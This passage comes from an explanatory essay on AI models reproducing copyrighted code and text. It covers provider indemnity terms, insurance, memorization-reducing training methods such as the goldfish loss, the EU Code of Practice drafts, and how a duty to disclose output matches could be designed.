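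The customer must keep a report of the tests and give it to Microsoft if someone makes a claim. This is one of the few rules that require a deployer to look for regurgitation, but the results go to Microsoft, not to users or authors. A report that shows a problem could also be evidence that the customer should have known about a particular copy.

For code, the customer can either block matches with known code or allow them with an annotation. If it allows them, it must comply with the licence cited for any output that leads to a claim. For text, it must block matches. The difference makes sense because open-source code, unlike most novels, comes with a licence that the customer can follow.

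Azure also lets a deployer send output to users while the filter is still checking it, so the filter may flag a passage after the user has received it. The customer then loses the indemnity for that passage if it is text, and keeps it for code only by complying with the cited licence.

### Shipping the GPL function

Suppose the employer sells a closed-source product that contains the twenty lines, and the GPL authors sue for copyright infringement. The table shows who would probably pay under three contracts, if the employer has a paid business plan and has met the other conditions.

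| What happened before the employer shipped the function | GitHub Copilot, bought through Microsoft | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches were blocked, but the filter missed this one | Microsoft | Google, until the authors complain | Unclear |
| A notice named the GPL, and the employer ignored it | The employer | The employer | The employer |
| A notice wrongly named the MIT licence, and the employer complied with it | Microsoft | Google, until the authors complain | Unclear |

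In the first case, the filter might have missed the function because the model renamed two variables. The employer used the setting that Microsoft requires and had no reason to suspect a match, so Microsoft should defend the employer and pay. But the employer has to show that it met the requirements, so it needs a record that the Block setting was on when Copilot produced the function.

Google would probably pay for the period before the authors complained, since its clause doesn't exclude outputs combined with other code. OpenAI's clause does exclude them, so OpenAI could refuse to pay even though the employer used every filter and didn't know about the match.

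If the employer allowed matches and a log entry named the GPL, Microsoft's requirements settle the question, because the employer had to comply with the cited licence and did not. It makes no difference that the programmer never opened the log. Google and OpenAI could argue that the employer disregarded a citation and should have known about the infringement.

The employer could have kept its protection under Microsoft's terms by complying with the GPL, but then the authors would have had much weaker grounds to sue. It could also have replaced the function and avoided the claim altogether.

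The indemnity is more useful when the match notice is wrong. Suppose Copilot's log listed only an MIT project that had copied the function from a GPL project without the original notice. An employer that relied on the log and included the MIT notice did what Microsoft required. If the GPL authors then sue, Microsoft should pay, unless the employer had some other reason to know that the log was wrong.

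Real notices can be less clear. A log entry might list forty projects under several licences, and Microsoft requires customers to "comply with cited licenses" without explaining what to do if those licences conflict. If the log shows NOASSERTION, there is no cited licence to comply with. The employer might argue that it has met the requirement, but Microsoft could reply that customers should be careful with code that has no known licence.

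Microsoft's pages are inconsistent about whether an employer can allow matches and still be protected. Its training page *Explore contractual protections in GitHub Copilot and disabling matching public code* says customers must block matches for GitHub to take responsibility. That was once the rule under Microsoft's terms, and a 2024 version, *GitHub Offerings*, denied protection to customers who had not set the filter.

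When GitHub made its match notices generally available, it announced that the indemnity would extend to customers who used them. In September 2024, it removed the Block requirement from its own terms and referred customers to Microsoft's list of required safeguards. The list should take priority over the training page, because the contract refers to the list.

### Can a match notice weaken the customer's protection?

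A customer can lose Microsoft's coverage by failing to act on a notice that its output matches existing code. If two customers shipped the same twenty lines, and only one had a log listing the GPL as the license for the matching code, that customer would have to pay its own lawyers and damages, while the other could have Microsoft pay. The notice gave the first customer a chance to avoid the lawsuit, but only if somebody read it. A customer that allows matches and has nobody to check the log is in a worse position than one that blocks them.

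Even a notice about trivial code can cause problems, because Microsoft's requirement to comply with cited licences has no exception for weak matches. GitHub's example log entry for the FizzBuzz exercise lists a project under GPL-3.0, and an employer could reasonably ignore an entry like that. If someone did sue, the employer might win the case but still have to pay for its own defence, and covering those legal costs is most of an indemnity's value against such a claim.

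Even when an employer blocks matches, Copilot's coding agent can produce matching code and flag it in its session log. The employer has used the required setting, but Microsoft could argue that the employer should have known about the match because it was in the log. It is unclear from the required safeguards how the rule requiring the setting and the rule about what the employer should have known apply together.

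So a cautious company has good reason to choose Block, even though its programmers will then rarely learn that a function has an author. Allowing matches makes sense for a company that will check each notice and either follow the licence or replace the code.

### What an indemnity leaves out

An indemnity covers the customer's costs but doesn't give the authors credit. They may not know it exists, and they have no rights under it. It can also make their lawsuit harder, because they may face Microsoft's lawyers when they expected a small software company's. But if they win, they can be more confident of being paid.

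An indemnity also does not give the employer permission to use the function, so a court can still order the employer to stop selling the product until it removes the code. OpenAI's agreement covers what the customer owes to a third party, so the employer would have to pay to rewrite the function and send its own customers an update. It would probably bear any lost sales too, because the agreement generally excludes indirect losses.

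Whether OpenAI pays could also depend on which claim the authors bring. Its indemnity covers claims that an output infringes an intellectual property right. If the authors sue for breach of the GPL as a contract, as the programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* are still doing with their licences, OpenAI could argue that the indemnity doesn't apply. The employer would reply that the contract claim is about the same copying.

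The promise to pay does not include a promise to tell the customer about matches. OpenAI's service terms state that generated code "may be subject to third party licenses", but this warning covers every output without identifying which ones are affected. It would be unfair to treat this general warning as proof that the employer should have known about a match in one function. If the filter misses the match, the employer may first learn of it from the authors' lawyer.

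### Disputes and insurance

The best-known lawsuits don't test these promises, because GEMA, the *New York Times* and the programmers in the Copilot case all sued AI companies rather than their customers. The NZ Herald suggested that claims against users may be hard to win, citing a judge who found it implausible that every image from an AI generator relied on copyrighted training images. That problem is smaller when a model reproduces a work, because the author can show the output next to the original.

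Disputes about whether a provider has to pay may also stay out of public view. OpenAI's agreement requires binding arbitration for disputes with customers, which is usually private, and companies often keep settlements confidential. A lack of published rulings would therefore be poor evidence that providers always pay.

The employer's own insurance may not help. A standard American general liability policy covers copyright infringement in the policyholder's advertisements, but generally not in the products the policyholder sells. The policy probably wouldn't cover the GPL authors' claim, whether or not AI wrote the function.

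Insurers can now narrow these policies further. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury or damage arising from the technology. A company whose AI-generated advertisement reproduced a song might have been covered under the old wording, but would not be under this exclusion.

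A software company is more likely to be covered by a technology errors and omissions policy, which insures against mistakes in its products and professional work. These policies vary, so the company would need to check whether its own covers copyright claims about code and whether it excludes AI.

A match notice can affect insurance too. The standard general liability policy excludes harm that the policyholder caused knowing it would violate someone's rights. This exclusion is narrower than the providers' "should have known" exclusions, so a notice in a log that nobody opened probably wouldn't trigger it, but one that the programmer read and ignored might.

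## Would a duty to disclose make developers train models that memorize less?

A developer that had to tell users whenever output matched its training data would have a reason to reduce the matches. The cheapest way to do that is probably to filter the output, which leaves the memorized text in the weights. Changing the training makes financial sense mainly when the developer also has to pay for text the model has memorized, and a developer in that position may prefer not to find out what its model has memorized.

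### What a developer could do

Suppose a law required a match notice every time a code assistant produced something like the twenty lines from the GPL project. The developer could:

- train the model to memorize less
- filter out matching code before the programmer sees it
- show the notices, even if some programmers then use the assistant less
- license the works, which makes the copying lawful
- stop looking for matches

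Licensing is practical for a music catalogue with one owner. Buick (2025) argues in *Copyright and AI training data* that finding and negotiating with every owner of the works in a whole training set would cost far too much. GPL code already comes with a licence open to anyone, so the developer's problem there is meeting its terms.

If the law requires developers to disclose only the matches they have detected, a developer could avoid the duty by not checking its model's output against the training data.

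### Removing duplicates

Because repetition drives memorization, developers could reduce memorization by deleting repeated text before training. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) sorts memorized passages into heavily duplicated text, predictable templates, and text that appeared only a few times in the training data. Heavily duplicated text made up most of the memorized passages at every model size.

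Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that deleting exact copies from training data is not enough to prevent memorization, because near-copies remain. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), a study of removing parts of a finished model, drew 20,000 memorized sequences from each of two Pythia models trained on deduplicated data.

The GPL function would be a hard case for deduplication. If a dozen projects had copied it with different variable names, removing exact duplicates would leave most of the copies. Even if only one copy remained, it might be one without the authors' names.

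### The goldfish loss

The loss is the error that training reduces, normally calculated over every token. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, leave some of the tokens out of this calculation:

loss = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here P is the probability that the model gives the correct token xᵢ, given all the tokens before it. Gᵢ is 0 for tokens the developer leaves out and 1 for the rest, and |G| is the number of tokens with Gᵢ = 1. The model still uses the omitted tokens as context, but it never learns to predict them at that point in the passage. If it later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess them, and a wrong guess tends to make the text diverge from the original.

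The GPL function is 200 tokens long. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 99.9 per cent, it will produce the whole function about 82 per cent of the time. If the developer left out a third of the tokens, and the model guesses each of those correctly 95 per cent of the time, that chance falls to about 3 per cent.

Leaving out tokens does much less to prevent short copies. By the same calculation, Hans and colleagues find that the chance of reproducing a 16-token passage falls only from 98 to 75 per cent. The method also does less to prevent copies of predictable text. If the model had a 99 per cent chance of guessing each of the function's missing tokens, it would still have a 45 per cent chance of producing the whole function. Code is often predictable, and Hans and colleagues suggest leaving out more tokens when training on it.

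The developer has to leave out the same tokens every time a passage appears, or the model could learn them from another copy. So the software decides whether to leave out each token based on the tokens just before it, 13 in the recommended setting, and the same preceding tokens always lead to the same decision. This works when programmers paste a function unchanged into different files. A renamed variable changes the decisions for the tokens just after it, so the model could still learn the whole function from several slightly different copies.

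Hans and colleagues first tried the method under extreme conditions, training a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on 100 Wikipedia articles, 100 times over. The model memorized 84 of the articles word for word with ordinary training, and none with a quarter of the tokens left out.

The researchers then trained a smaller model from scratch on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages that each appeared 50 times. When they left out a quarter or a third of the tokens, the model reproduced about as much of those passages as a model that had never seen them.

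The drawback is that the model learns from less of its text. The version that left out a quarter of the text needed 26.7 billion tokens, a third more, to match ordinary training on 20 billion. The two kinds of model scored about the same on general benchmarks.

*A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) presents TokenSwap, which changes how a finished model picks its tokens, and reports that it suppressed memorized text about as well as the goldfish loss did when it left out a third of the tokens. TokenSwap needs no retraining, but it doesn't change the weights, so the model still contains the memorized text.

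Even with the goldfish loss, a model learns most of the tokens in every passage, so Hans and colleagues could still tell which articles it had trained on. One of their tests identified well over 60 per cent of those articles while wrongly flagging only one in a thousand others. An author could use such a test to show that a developer had trained on a book, even if the model could not reproduce it.

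### Apertus

Apertus is a family of open models from three Swiss public institutions: the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the supercomputing centre CSCS. Its first technical report, *Apertus* (2025), confirms that the developers used the goldfish loss for both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter model. They left out only 2 per cent of tokens, far fewer than Hans and colleagues did. Making up for that takes about 2 per cent more text, which is much easier to accept than a third more.

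This low rate worked well on books. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compares 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same passages 128 times. The passages came from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. With ordinary training, the model scored above 0.95 on most passages, on an overlap scale where 1 is an exact copy. With the goldfish loss, the model's scores stayed below 0.4, and it did about as well as the ordinary model on general benchmarks.

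This method might work less well on code. At a rate of 2 per cent, the developer would leave out only about four of the GPL function's 200 tokens. If the model predicted each of those correctly 95 per cent of the time, it would still produce the whole function two times in three.

The rate also happens to match the passage length in the standard memorization test, so a 50-token passage will contain one omitted token on average. If the model guesses that token wrong, the passage no longer counts as a match, even if a reader would still recognise the text. The low overlap scores suggest that the Gutenberg passages changed by much more than a few words, but a regulator who relied on the 50-token test alone couldn't tell whether a passage had changed by one word or by many.

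*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers kept the same settings for the next version and extended the method to images and audio.

So the method is practical at a realistic scale. Apertus is much weaker evidence that a disclosure duty would lead other developers to use the method. Its developers publish their training data, leave out restrictively licensed material and honour website owners' opt-outs retroactively. The commitments behind these practices probably also explain their choice of training method. They also had less to gain from an output filter, because anyone can download the weights and run the model without one.

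### When memorization is useful

Sometimes the user wants the exact text. A company that ships MIT-licensed code has to include the words of the licence, and a lawyer quoting a statute can't use a paraphrase. *From Upload to Output Filters* (De Cock, 2025) gives the example of a company that deliberately trains a model to repeat its own technical documentation.

The goldfish loss can also keep a model from learning ordinary facts. Hans and colleagues warn that if the software used only seven preceding tokens, a model might never learn that "Power" completes "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power". Using more tokens makes this less likely, because longer sequences rarely recur word for word.

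A model is more likely to miss rare facts than common ones. It can learn the date of a famous battle from thousands of differently worded sentences. But if a minor composer's birth year appears in only one sentence, a developer that leaves out a quarter of the tokens has roughly a one in four chance of leaving out the year. At the rate used for Apertus, the chance is one in fifty.

Models trained to memorize less, called goldfish models, still seem to learn most facts. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, a model trained without the Wikipedia passages did poorly, and adding them helped the goldfish models as much as the ordinary one. A system with web search can also look up exact quotations and link to them.

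A developer could limit the damage by using the goldfish loss only on risky sources, such as collections of novels. It could also try to identify the passages the model is most likely to memorize. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) describes two warning signs in fine-tuning: the model already predicts the passage very well, or its error on the passage falls unusually fast after a single training step. Some passages that models later memorized showed neither sign.

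Rewarding developers simply for a low memorization rate would be a mistake, because they could lower the rate by making their models worse at reciting the MIT licence, which would help nobody.

### An example with invented figures

An example with invented figures shows why the kind of liability matters. A code assistant produces 50,000 matches a year, and each notice costs the developer $0.20 because some programmers use the product less. The notices cost $10,000 a year in total.

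An output filter costs $5,000 a year and removes 90 per cent of the matches, while a change to training costs $40,000 a year and removes 80 per cent. The last column adds $100,000 a year in liability for the developer, which falls in proportion to any reduction in the memorized text in the weights.

| Response | Cost of the response | Cost of remaining notices | Total | Total with liability for the weights |
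|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices only | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $110,000 |
| Output filter | $5,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 | $106,000 |
| Training change | $40,000 | $2,000 | $42,000 | $62,000 |

If the developer's only duty is to show notices, the filter is clearly its better option. More users wouldn't change that, because the filter also removes more matches than the training change does. If the developer is also liable for the training data held in the model's weights, the training change becomes the better option once that liability passes $45,000, with these figures.

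If the $100,000 depends instead on the copies that reach users, the filter removes 90 per cent of those copies and its total cost is $16,000, while the training change still costs $62,000. A court that counts only outputs therefore gives the developer a reason to buy a filter. So does the *Bartz* ruling, which favoured a company that had one. The Munich rulings on model weights give developers a reason to change their training.

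A developer could also stop measuring memorization and send no notices. Suppose that without the developer's own records, authors could prove only a fifth of the liability for the weights. The developer would then expect to pay $20,000, which is less than any total in the last column. The training change would be the better choice only if the expected penalty for failing to measure were more than $42,000.

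Real developers also have to consider timing, because they can use a filter to block a newly discovered match the next day but can't apply a better training method until they train their next model.

### How the EU Code came to target outputs

The drafts of the EU's Code of Practice show which of these duties developers were willing to accept. The drafters changed the measure on copied outputs in every version.

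| Version | What it asked of developers |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Avoid overfitting (encouraged), and have business customers promise to prevent repeated close copies |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Make best efforts to prevent overfitting |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Make reasonable efforts to limit memorization that leads to repeated infringing outputs |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Use appropriate and proportionate safeguards against infringing outputs |

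The second draft targeted overfitting, which occurs when a model matches its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. This was a poor target because, as Hans and colleagues note, the usual remedies for overfitting don't prevent memorization in language models. A developer could have followed the draft and still released a model that reproduced novels.

Much of the criticism came from outside the industry. COMMUNIA's *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) reports that both AI companies and civil society groups opposed the first version in the drafters' working group. They argued that the AI Act's copyright clause did not cover products that other companies build on a model. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for users' rights and the public domain, also worried that filters can't tell an infringing copy from a lawful quotation or parody.

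The second draft of the GPAI Code of Practice dropped the demands on business customers. COMMUNIA's *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) still called for removing the overfitting measure, and reported that some participants thought a model might need to overfit to perform its task. De Cock, a lobbyist who works for technology companies and non-profits, also wanted the measure deleted, fearing that developers would read it as requiring filters.

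Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025), in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, replaced the term "overfitting" with "memorization", which was much closer to the real problem. COMMUNIA welcomed the change in *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Even Bruegel, which criticised the draft as too strict on copyright in *The European Union is continuing to unnecessarily restrict access to copyright-protected content* (2025), agreed that models should not reproduce protected works in their answers. Rightsholders rejected the whole draft in STM's *Joint statement on the third draft*.

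The drafters also dropped memorization from the final text. According to COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice*, the Chair told participants that "memorisation" is a technical term with no legal definition. That isn't a very good reason, since the drafters could have defined it, although they would have had to choose a threshold that researchers don't agree on. Given the Chair's explanation, there is also no clear evidence that developers lobbied the word out of the Code. Companies opposed the first version, but the group that has described the drafting in most detail liked the memorization wording.

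A developer can meet the final measure with a filter, without changing how it trains its models. This is an odd outcome for COMMUNIA, which had spent months opposing filters.

Developers resisted disclosure itself. When the Commission consulted on the template for training data summaries, rightsholders and civil society groups wanted a complete list of the websites used, while AI companies opposed naming any. The second draft of the Code required developers to publish a summary of their copyright policy, but the third only encouraged it. The drafters also dropped the separate performance indicators for each measure, moving some into the main text and deleting others, according to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*.

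### What signatories report

In March 2026, companies that had signed the Code met the Commission to compare their methods for preventing infringing outputs. Digital Watch's *EU advances AI copyright safeguards through GPAI taskforce discussions* reports that they described measures at every stage, from choosing data to training and deployment. One approach combined training on licensed works with a system that looks for similarities between outputs and their sources, so that the owners can be paid.

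So at least some signatories say they do more than filter. But Digital Watch names no companies and gives no results, and a company has an incentive to describe its methods favorably to its regulator. When the group discussed copyright again in July, it discussed web crawlers, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

Tests of actual models are less encouraging. Anthropic signed the Code, yet Ding and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 reproduced far more material from existing projects than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 did. Signing the Code evidently doesn't guarantee that each new model copies less than the last. The finding doesn't show that Anthropic broke its commitment, since the projects were public and many open-source licences allow copying.

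### How disclosure could backfire

There is no direct evidence of how developers would respond to a duty to disclose matches. None of the main laws now in force requires such disclosure, so nobody has been able to compare models from before and after such a rule. Both sides argue instead from rules about training data and from other industries.

The main worry is that developers' measurements of memorization could become evidence against them. Buick cites a 2024 *Washington Post* investigation which found that many AI companies don't keep internal records of their training data, because they fear that someone could use the records against them in court. A memorization test, which examines a model's output rather than its training data, is more dangerous to a developer than a list of sources because it can link the model to a particular book.

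Developers have also become more secretive. OpenAI named the main sources of GPT-3's training data in 2020, but for GPT-4 it said only that it had used publicly available and licensed data. It cited competition and safety. Buick finds these reasons largely unconvincing and notes that many suspect the real motive is to avoid copyright claims. But disclosure was voluntary, so this suggests that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from volunteering information, which is partly an argument for requiring it.

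A weak requirement might not help. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, describe three common fallacies in disclosure rules:

- The rule asks for information that doesn't serve its purpose.
- Nobody checks whether companies comply or whether what they publish is true.
- The information is accurate but changes nothing.

A published memorization rate could easily fail in the first way, since it is only an average.

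Shen and colleagues point out that a company may rationally choose to break a disclosure rule. California's training data law, AB 2013, would probably be enforced through penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, far less than an honest disclosure could cost the company in a copyright claim. The AI Act's fines are much harder to ignore.

Sesame labelling is an example of the third fallacy. After the United States required companies to label sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because reporting too much was less risky for companies than reporting too little. An AI developer could similarly attach a vague notice to every output, and OpenAI's standing warning about third-party licences is already close to that.

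A developer could avoid sending notices by filtering out every output that matches its training data. This would spare its users a legal risk, but authors could no longer come across outputs showing that the model had memorized their work.

Buick adds that transparency only helps people enforce the rights they already have. Those rights differ between countries. Japan and Singapore, for example, have broad exceptions that allow training on copyrighted works. A duty to disclose gives a developer little reason to reduce memorization in a country where it owes the author nothing when its model memorizes a book.

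### Audits, legal protection and customers

If a developer stops measuring memorization, the simplest response is to have someone else measure it. Outsiders can check claims about memorization more easily than claims about training data. Shen and colleagues explain that an outsider can't confirm a general description of a dataset by examining the finished model. But an auditor with the model and the text of a book can rerun a memorization test and check the developer's figure.

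Audits need money and staff. Shen and colleagues cite American nutrition labels, where random checks in 1994 found that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agencies later stopped doing random checks. Shen and colleagues recommend giving one agency clear responsibility and enough resources, with penalties proportional to the violation.

Some developers publish memorization tests voluntarily. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a paper on a collection of Portuguese web text, tested a model by giving it the first half of sampled documents and comparing its continuation with the second half. In more than 99 per cent of cases, no more than six words in a row matched. This is a welcome result, but a developer would probably be less willing to publish a bad one.

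The law could encourage developers to run tests that may give less flattering results by protecting those that measure in good faith. For example, it could prevent courts from treating a test as proof of wilful infringement. But broad protection could weaken the incentive to train models that memorize less. In the invented example, suppose the law kept test results out of court, and authors could prove only $30,000 of the liability. The filter would cost $36,000 in total and the training change $48,000, so the developer would measure honestly but choose the filter and leave the text in the weights. A narrower protection that still let authors run their own tests and sue over what they found would preserve more of the incentive.

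Customers could also push developers to do better. Shen and colleagues doubt that this works for training data, because nearly every developer trains on as much of the internet as it can, so customers have no real alternative. But the models that Ding and colleagues tested varied enormously in how much they memorized, so a software company that saw such figures could choose a model that memorizes less.

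But most customers want to keep copied code out of their products, and a filter does that. They can also lose their indemnity if they ignore a notice, so many would rather have the developer block the match. Customers who download a model and run it themselves have the most reason to care about the weights. They can't count on the developer's filter, and if the weights are an infringing copy, they made another by downloading them.

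## What should a disclosure duty contain?

A law requiring companies to tell users about matches like the twenty lines from the GPL project would have to specify which matches count, which company sends the notice, what it contains, when it appears and who receives it. Most existing proposals settle only one or two of these points, and several are mainly about training data.

### What authors, publishers and developers want

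Authors and publishers want credit, usually along with permission and payment. In 2024 the Society of Authors asked AI developers to identify the works they had used, credit the authors, and pay for past and future uses, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024). The association of Europe's public broadcasters and news publishers jointly issued five demands (EBU, 2025). One is that the original news source behind AI-generated material must be "apparent and accessible to citizens".

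In *The New Art Forgers*, law professor Geddes proposes a right of attribution that would apply only to AI. Developers would have to disclose copyrighted training data in each output's metadata, the information stored in a file alongside its content. The main example is a model that someone known as 5you trained only on works by the late illustrator Kim Jung Gi. Each image could carry a note that the model had learned from Kim's works and that he had not endorsed the image. Geddes prefers a right of attribution to a looser test for infringement because it protects artists' reputations and leaves other people free to imitate a style.

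Crediting every work in the training data works less well for a model trained on billions of works, because every output would carry the same enormous list. Open-source software already has this problem. Credits can run to tens of thousands of pages, and some companies pass on a project's entire source code because that is easier than listing the credits.

Geddes considers requiring credit only when one owner's work makes up more than half of the training data. In a dataset the size of OLMo 2's, the 200-token GPL function would fall short of that threshold by a factor of more than ten billion. Geddes recognizes the problem that a single answer can depend entirely on a work that is a tiny part of the dataset, and concludes that it is better to credit sources for each output. Yet Geddes recommends a legal duty to disclose training data, modelled on the EU's AI Act.

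Creative Commons, whose six standard licences all require attribution, also wants AI systems to name their sources. Its *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) argues that credit lets readers check a claim and brings authors recognition and traffic. It warns, though, that "onerous or impractical requirements" could stop people from reusing material for legitimate purposes. A developer may know only the address of a web page that contains one person's text, another's comments and a third's photographs.

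That difficulty mostly concerns training data, not pages a system retrieves while answering. Even so, Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI* cites a study in which leading models with web search gave no attribution in more than 30 per cent of responses. In June 2026 the UK's competition regulator ordered Google to take steps to attribute its search content clearly and accurately. A legislature could, without waiting for better research, extend that requirement to every chatbot that searches the web.

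On August 25, 2026, Japan's government adopted a voluntary scheme that covers disclosure of training data, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data*. Under the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, a user who finds that an output resembles something on a website can send the AI company the output, the prompt and the web address, and ask whether the training data included that address. The user must promise not to use the answer in a lawsuit. Rightsholders who are suing or preparing to sue can ask the same question under a separate principle. A company can decline if it explains why.

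This would not help the programmer much, because a user has to find the source before asking about it. The scheme may not cover the date function, since it focuses on creative works such as music, manga and games.

CCIA (2026), the trade group that supported GitHub in the programmers' appeal, objected to an earlier draft. It said that individual requests would burden developers and let people gather evidence before suing, and that the disclosures could expose trade secrets. It added that some providers keep few records of prompts and outputs to protect privacy, and that attributing outputs to sources is infeasible because models don't store works as separate records.

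The last objection is a good argument against requiring disclosure of influence, which would have to be traced, but it is weak against requiring reports of long copies, because GitHub's search already finds them. The privacy objection is stronger, especially if the duty includes telling authors.

### Which matches should count

Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, describe three possible grounds for credit: the output resembles a work, the work influenced the model, or the developer used the work at all. They leave the choice open because they want authors, users and companies to negotiate a rule for each field. Novelists may care most about a borrowed story arc, and academics about a borrowed claim.

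The easiest rule to follow is to credit every work the developer used, since nobody has to trace an output to its sources. This may satisfy people who share their data freely and want only public acknowledgement, but it can't warn a user about a particular output. Crediting works by their influence on an output is better suited to dividing payments than to notifying users of a match. The remaining option is to disclose the works an output resembles, and a law could define resemblance by copyright's test or by the length of the match.

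Copyright's test for similarity would cover what authors can sue over, including short, distinctive lines, and leave out long passages that nobody owns. But software can't apply that test, so a company would need a legal judgement on every output. Each notice would also look like an admission of infringement, so the company would have good reason to decide that nothing was similar enough to disclose.

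A fixed match length is a crude trigger for disclosure, but developers, users and auditors can all check it. Fifty tokens is a sensible starting point because a match that long is rarely a coincidence. The rule should also cover near-verbatim copies, since otherwise renaming two variables in copied code would be enough to avoid disclosure. It should state that a notice is not an admission of infringement.

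A length rule wouldn't cover borrowed ideas. Geddes reports that Claude reproduced the theory of contextual integrity without naming its author, Helen Nissenbaum. Copyright doesn't protect ideas either, so this gap seems acceptable in a rule about copying.

Models often reproduce standard templates and licences, such as the MIT licence, and these matches don't need a notice even when they are long. Wührl and colleagues suggest crediting only relatively rare material. But a law should not measure rarity by counting copies, because a GPL function that forty projects have copied would then count as common and go uncredited. The law could instead exempt a published list of standard texts, along with passages that contain nothing distinctive.

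When AI output reproduces a work in the public domain, the notice should name the author but leave out any licence warning. Anyone may copy a page of *Frankenstein*, but a student who asked for an original ghost story and received that page would want to know that Mary Shelley wrote it.

### Who should owe the duty

It makes sense to divide the duty between the developer and the deployer, as the EU does for labelling AI-generated content. The developer has the training data and could build a single search tool for all the products that use its model, while the deployer has the outputs and can reach the user.

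The developer would supply the tool that searches the training data for matches, and the deployer would run outputs through it and show the results. The law could also require deployers to display citations like those Google's API already sends them.

Without such a tool, a deployer that has never seen the training data can search only public collections, as GitHub does. Under the Japanese Cabinet Office's code, a deployer that can't answer a request names the developer, and the user has to start again there. A company that adapts someone else's general model for an industry is responsible only for its own changes. But fine-tuning can make a model reproduce books that the original model had memorized, and each company could then blame the other.

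Open-weight models are harder still, because their developers never see what the models produce after somebody downloads them. A company that builds a product on the model can send the notices, but if a programmer runs it on a laptop, there is no separate deployer to send them.

The law could require the developer to offer a searchable index of the training data. But OLMoTrace, which searches such an index, needs 40 terabytes of disk space, so most users would have to search on the developer's servers. People who run a model at home to keep their work private wouldn't want to send their outputs there. Creative Commons also warns against heavy burdens on open-source and non-commercial development. A law could exempt non-commercial developers and still cover Meta, whose Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce a whole *Harry Potter* novel.

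### What the notice says and when it appears

Creative Commons recommends that a credit include the title, author, source and licence. A match notice should give the same details where the software can find them. It should say that the output matches a certain file rather than that it came from that file, because a search can establish only the match. If the model changed the words, the notice should say so, since authors may not want their names on altered text.

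If the search finds forty projects, Wührl and colleagues would show the oldest first, so that nobody could earn credit by making copies. They would also limit how many sources appear, but that limit should not hide a conflict between licences. If the oldest project uses the GPL and the other thirty-nine use the MIT licence, the programmer needs to see both licences.

A notice beside a code suggestion lets the programmer reject the suggestion before other code depends on it. A check just before release would interrupt programmers less, because they discard many suggestions before then and most licence conditions apply only to distribution. For someone reading suggestions one at a time, the immediate notice is probably better, because code is easiest to replace on the day it is added.

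A coding agent can write thousands of lines that no human reads, and a notice in its log may go unread too, so the later check makes more sense here. Before anyone merges or publishes the code, the software could produce one report grouped by source and block the merge or release until somebody has dealt with any copyleft matches. The agent could make many of the fixes itself by adding missing MIT notices and rewriting GPL functions.

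A report for the whole project would also make large-scale copying obvious. Ding and colleagues found that some agents' code overlapped with an existing project by as much as 98 per cent. A project-level report could disclose this in one sentence, while a line-by-line log might need thousands of entries.

### User, author or regulator

Only the user can drop the code or follow its licence before anybody ships it, so notifying the user does the most immediate good. But if only users receive notices, the GPL authors still won't know that the assistant reproduces their function.

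Wührl and colleagues imagine a writing assistant that would tell both the user and the author when its output resembles the author's work. It would log each notice where the author and publisher could see it. The author would be paid a small amount for each notice shown, and more if the user kept the text. They call this a moonshot, partly because it needs a way to search for similar plots and characters, which doesn't yet exist.

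The European Parliament's resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) asks for a list of every protected work used. It also suggests that a trusted intermediary, such as the EU's intellectual property office, notify rightsholders when companies use their content and assess whether companies disclose what they should. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) recommends only that developers voluntarily answer rightsholders who ask about particular web domains, though it promises to explore further mechanisms.

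Notices to authors can harm users. If GitHub told the GPL authors that a programmer at a named company had received their function, it would reveal something about that company's unreleased product. GitHub might also have to keep records that some providers avoid keeping, as CCIA points out.

Disclosing totals would avoid most of this problem. The authors could learn that the assistant had reproduced their function 300 times in three months without learning who received it. The deployer could count matches without storing prompts. The authors could ask the developer to address the copying, although they still couldn't tell which products contained their code. A regulator could use totals for all works to see whether a new model copies more than the previous one.

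### Three outputs

Suppose a law required deployers to show a match notice whenever an output contained at least fifty tokens of near-verbatim text from an existing work other than a standard text. The notice would give the work's title, author, source and licence.

For the GPL function, this would work well. The programmer doesn't know that the code has an author, and can easily replace it or follow the licence. Some evidence suggests that programmers respond to such information. *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects* (2018) reports what happened when researchers told people that their projects contained code copied from Stack Overflow without credit. Many wrote back to thank them, and the team behind OpenJDK, a widely used version of Java, replaced the code because of legal concerns. The copying was done by people rather than AI, and only about 12 per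 cent of those contacted answered the accompanying survey, so the grateful ones may not be typical.

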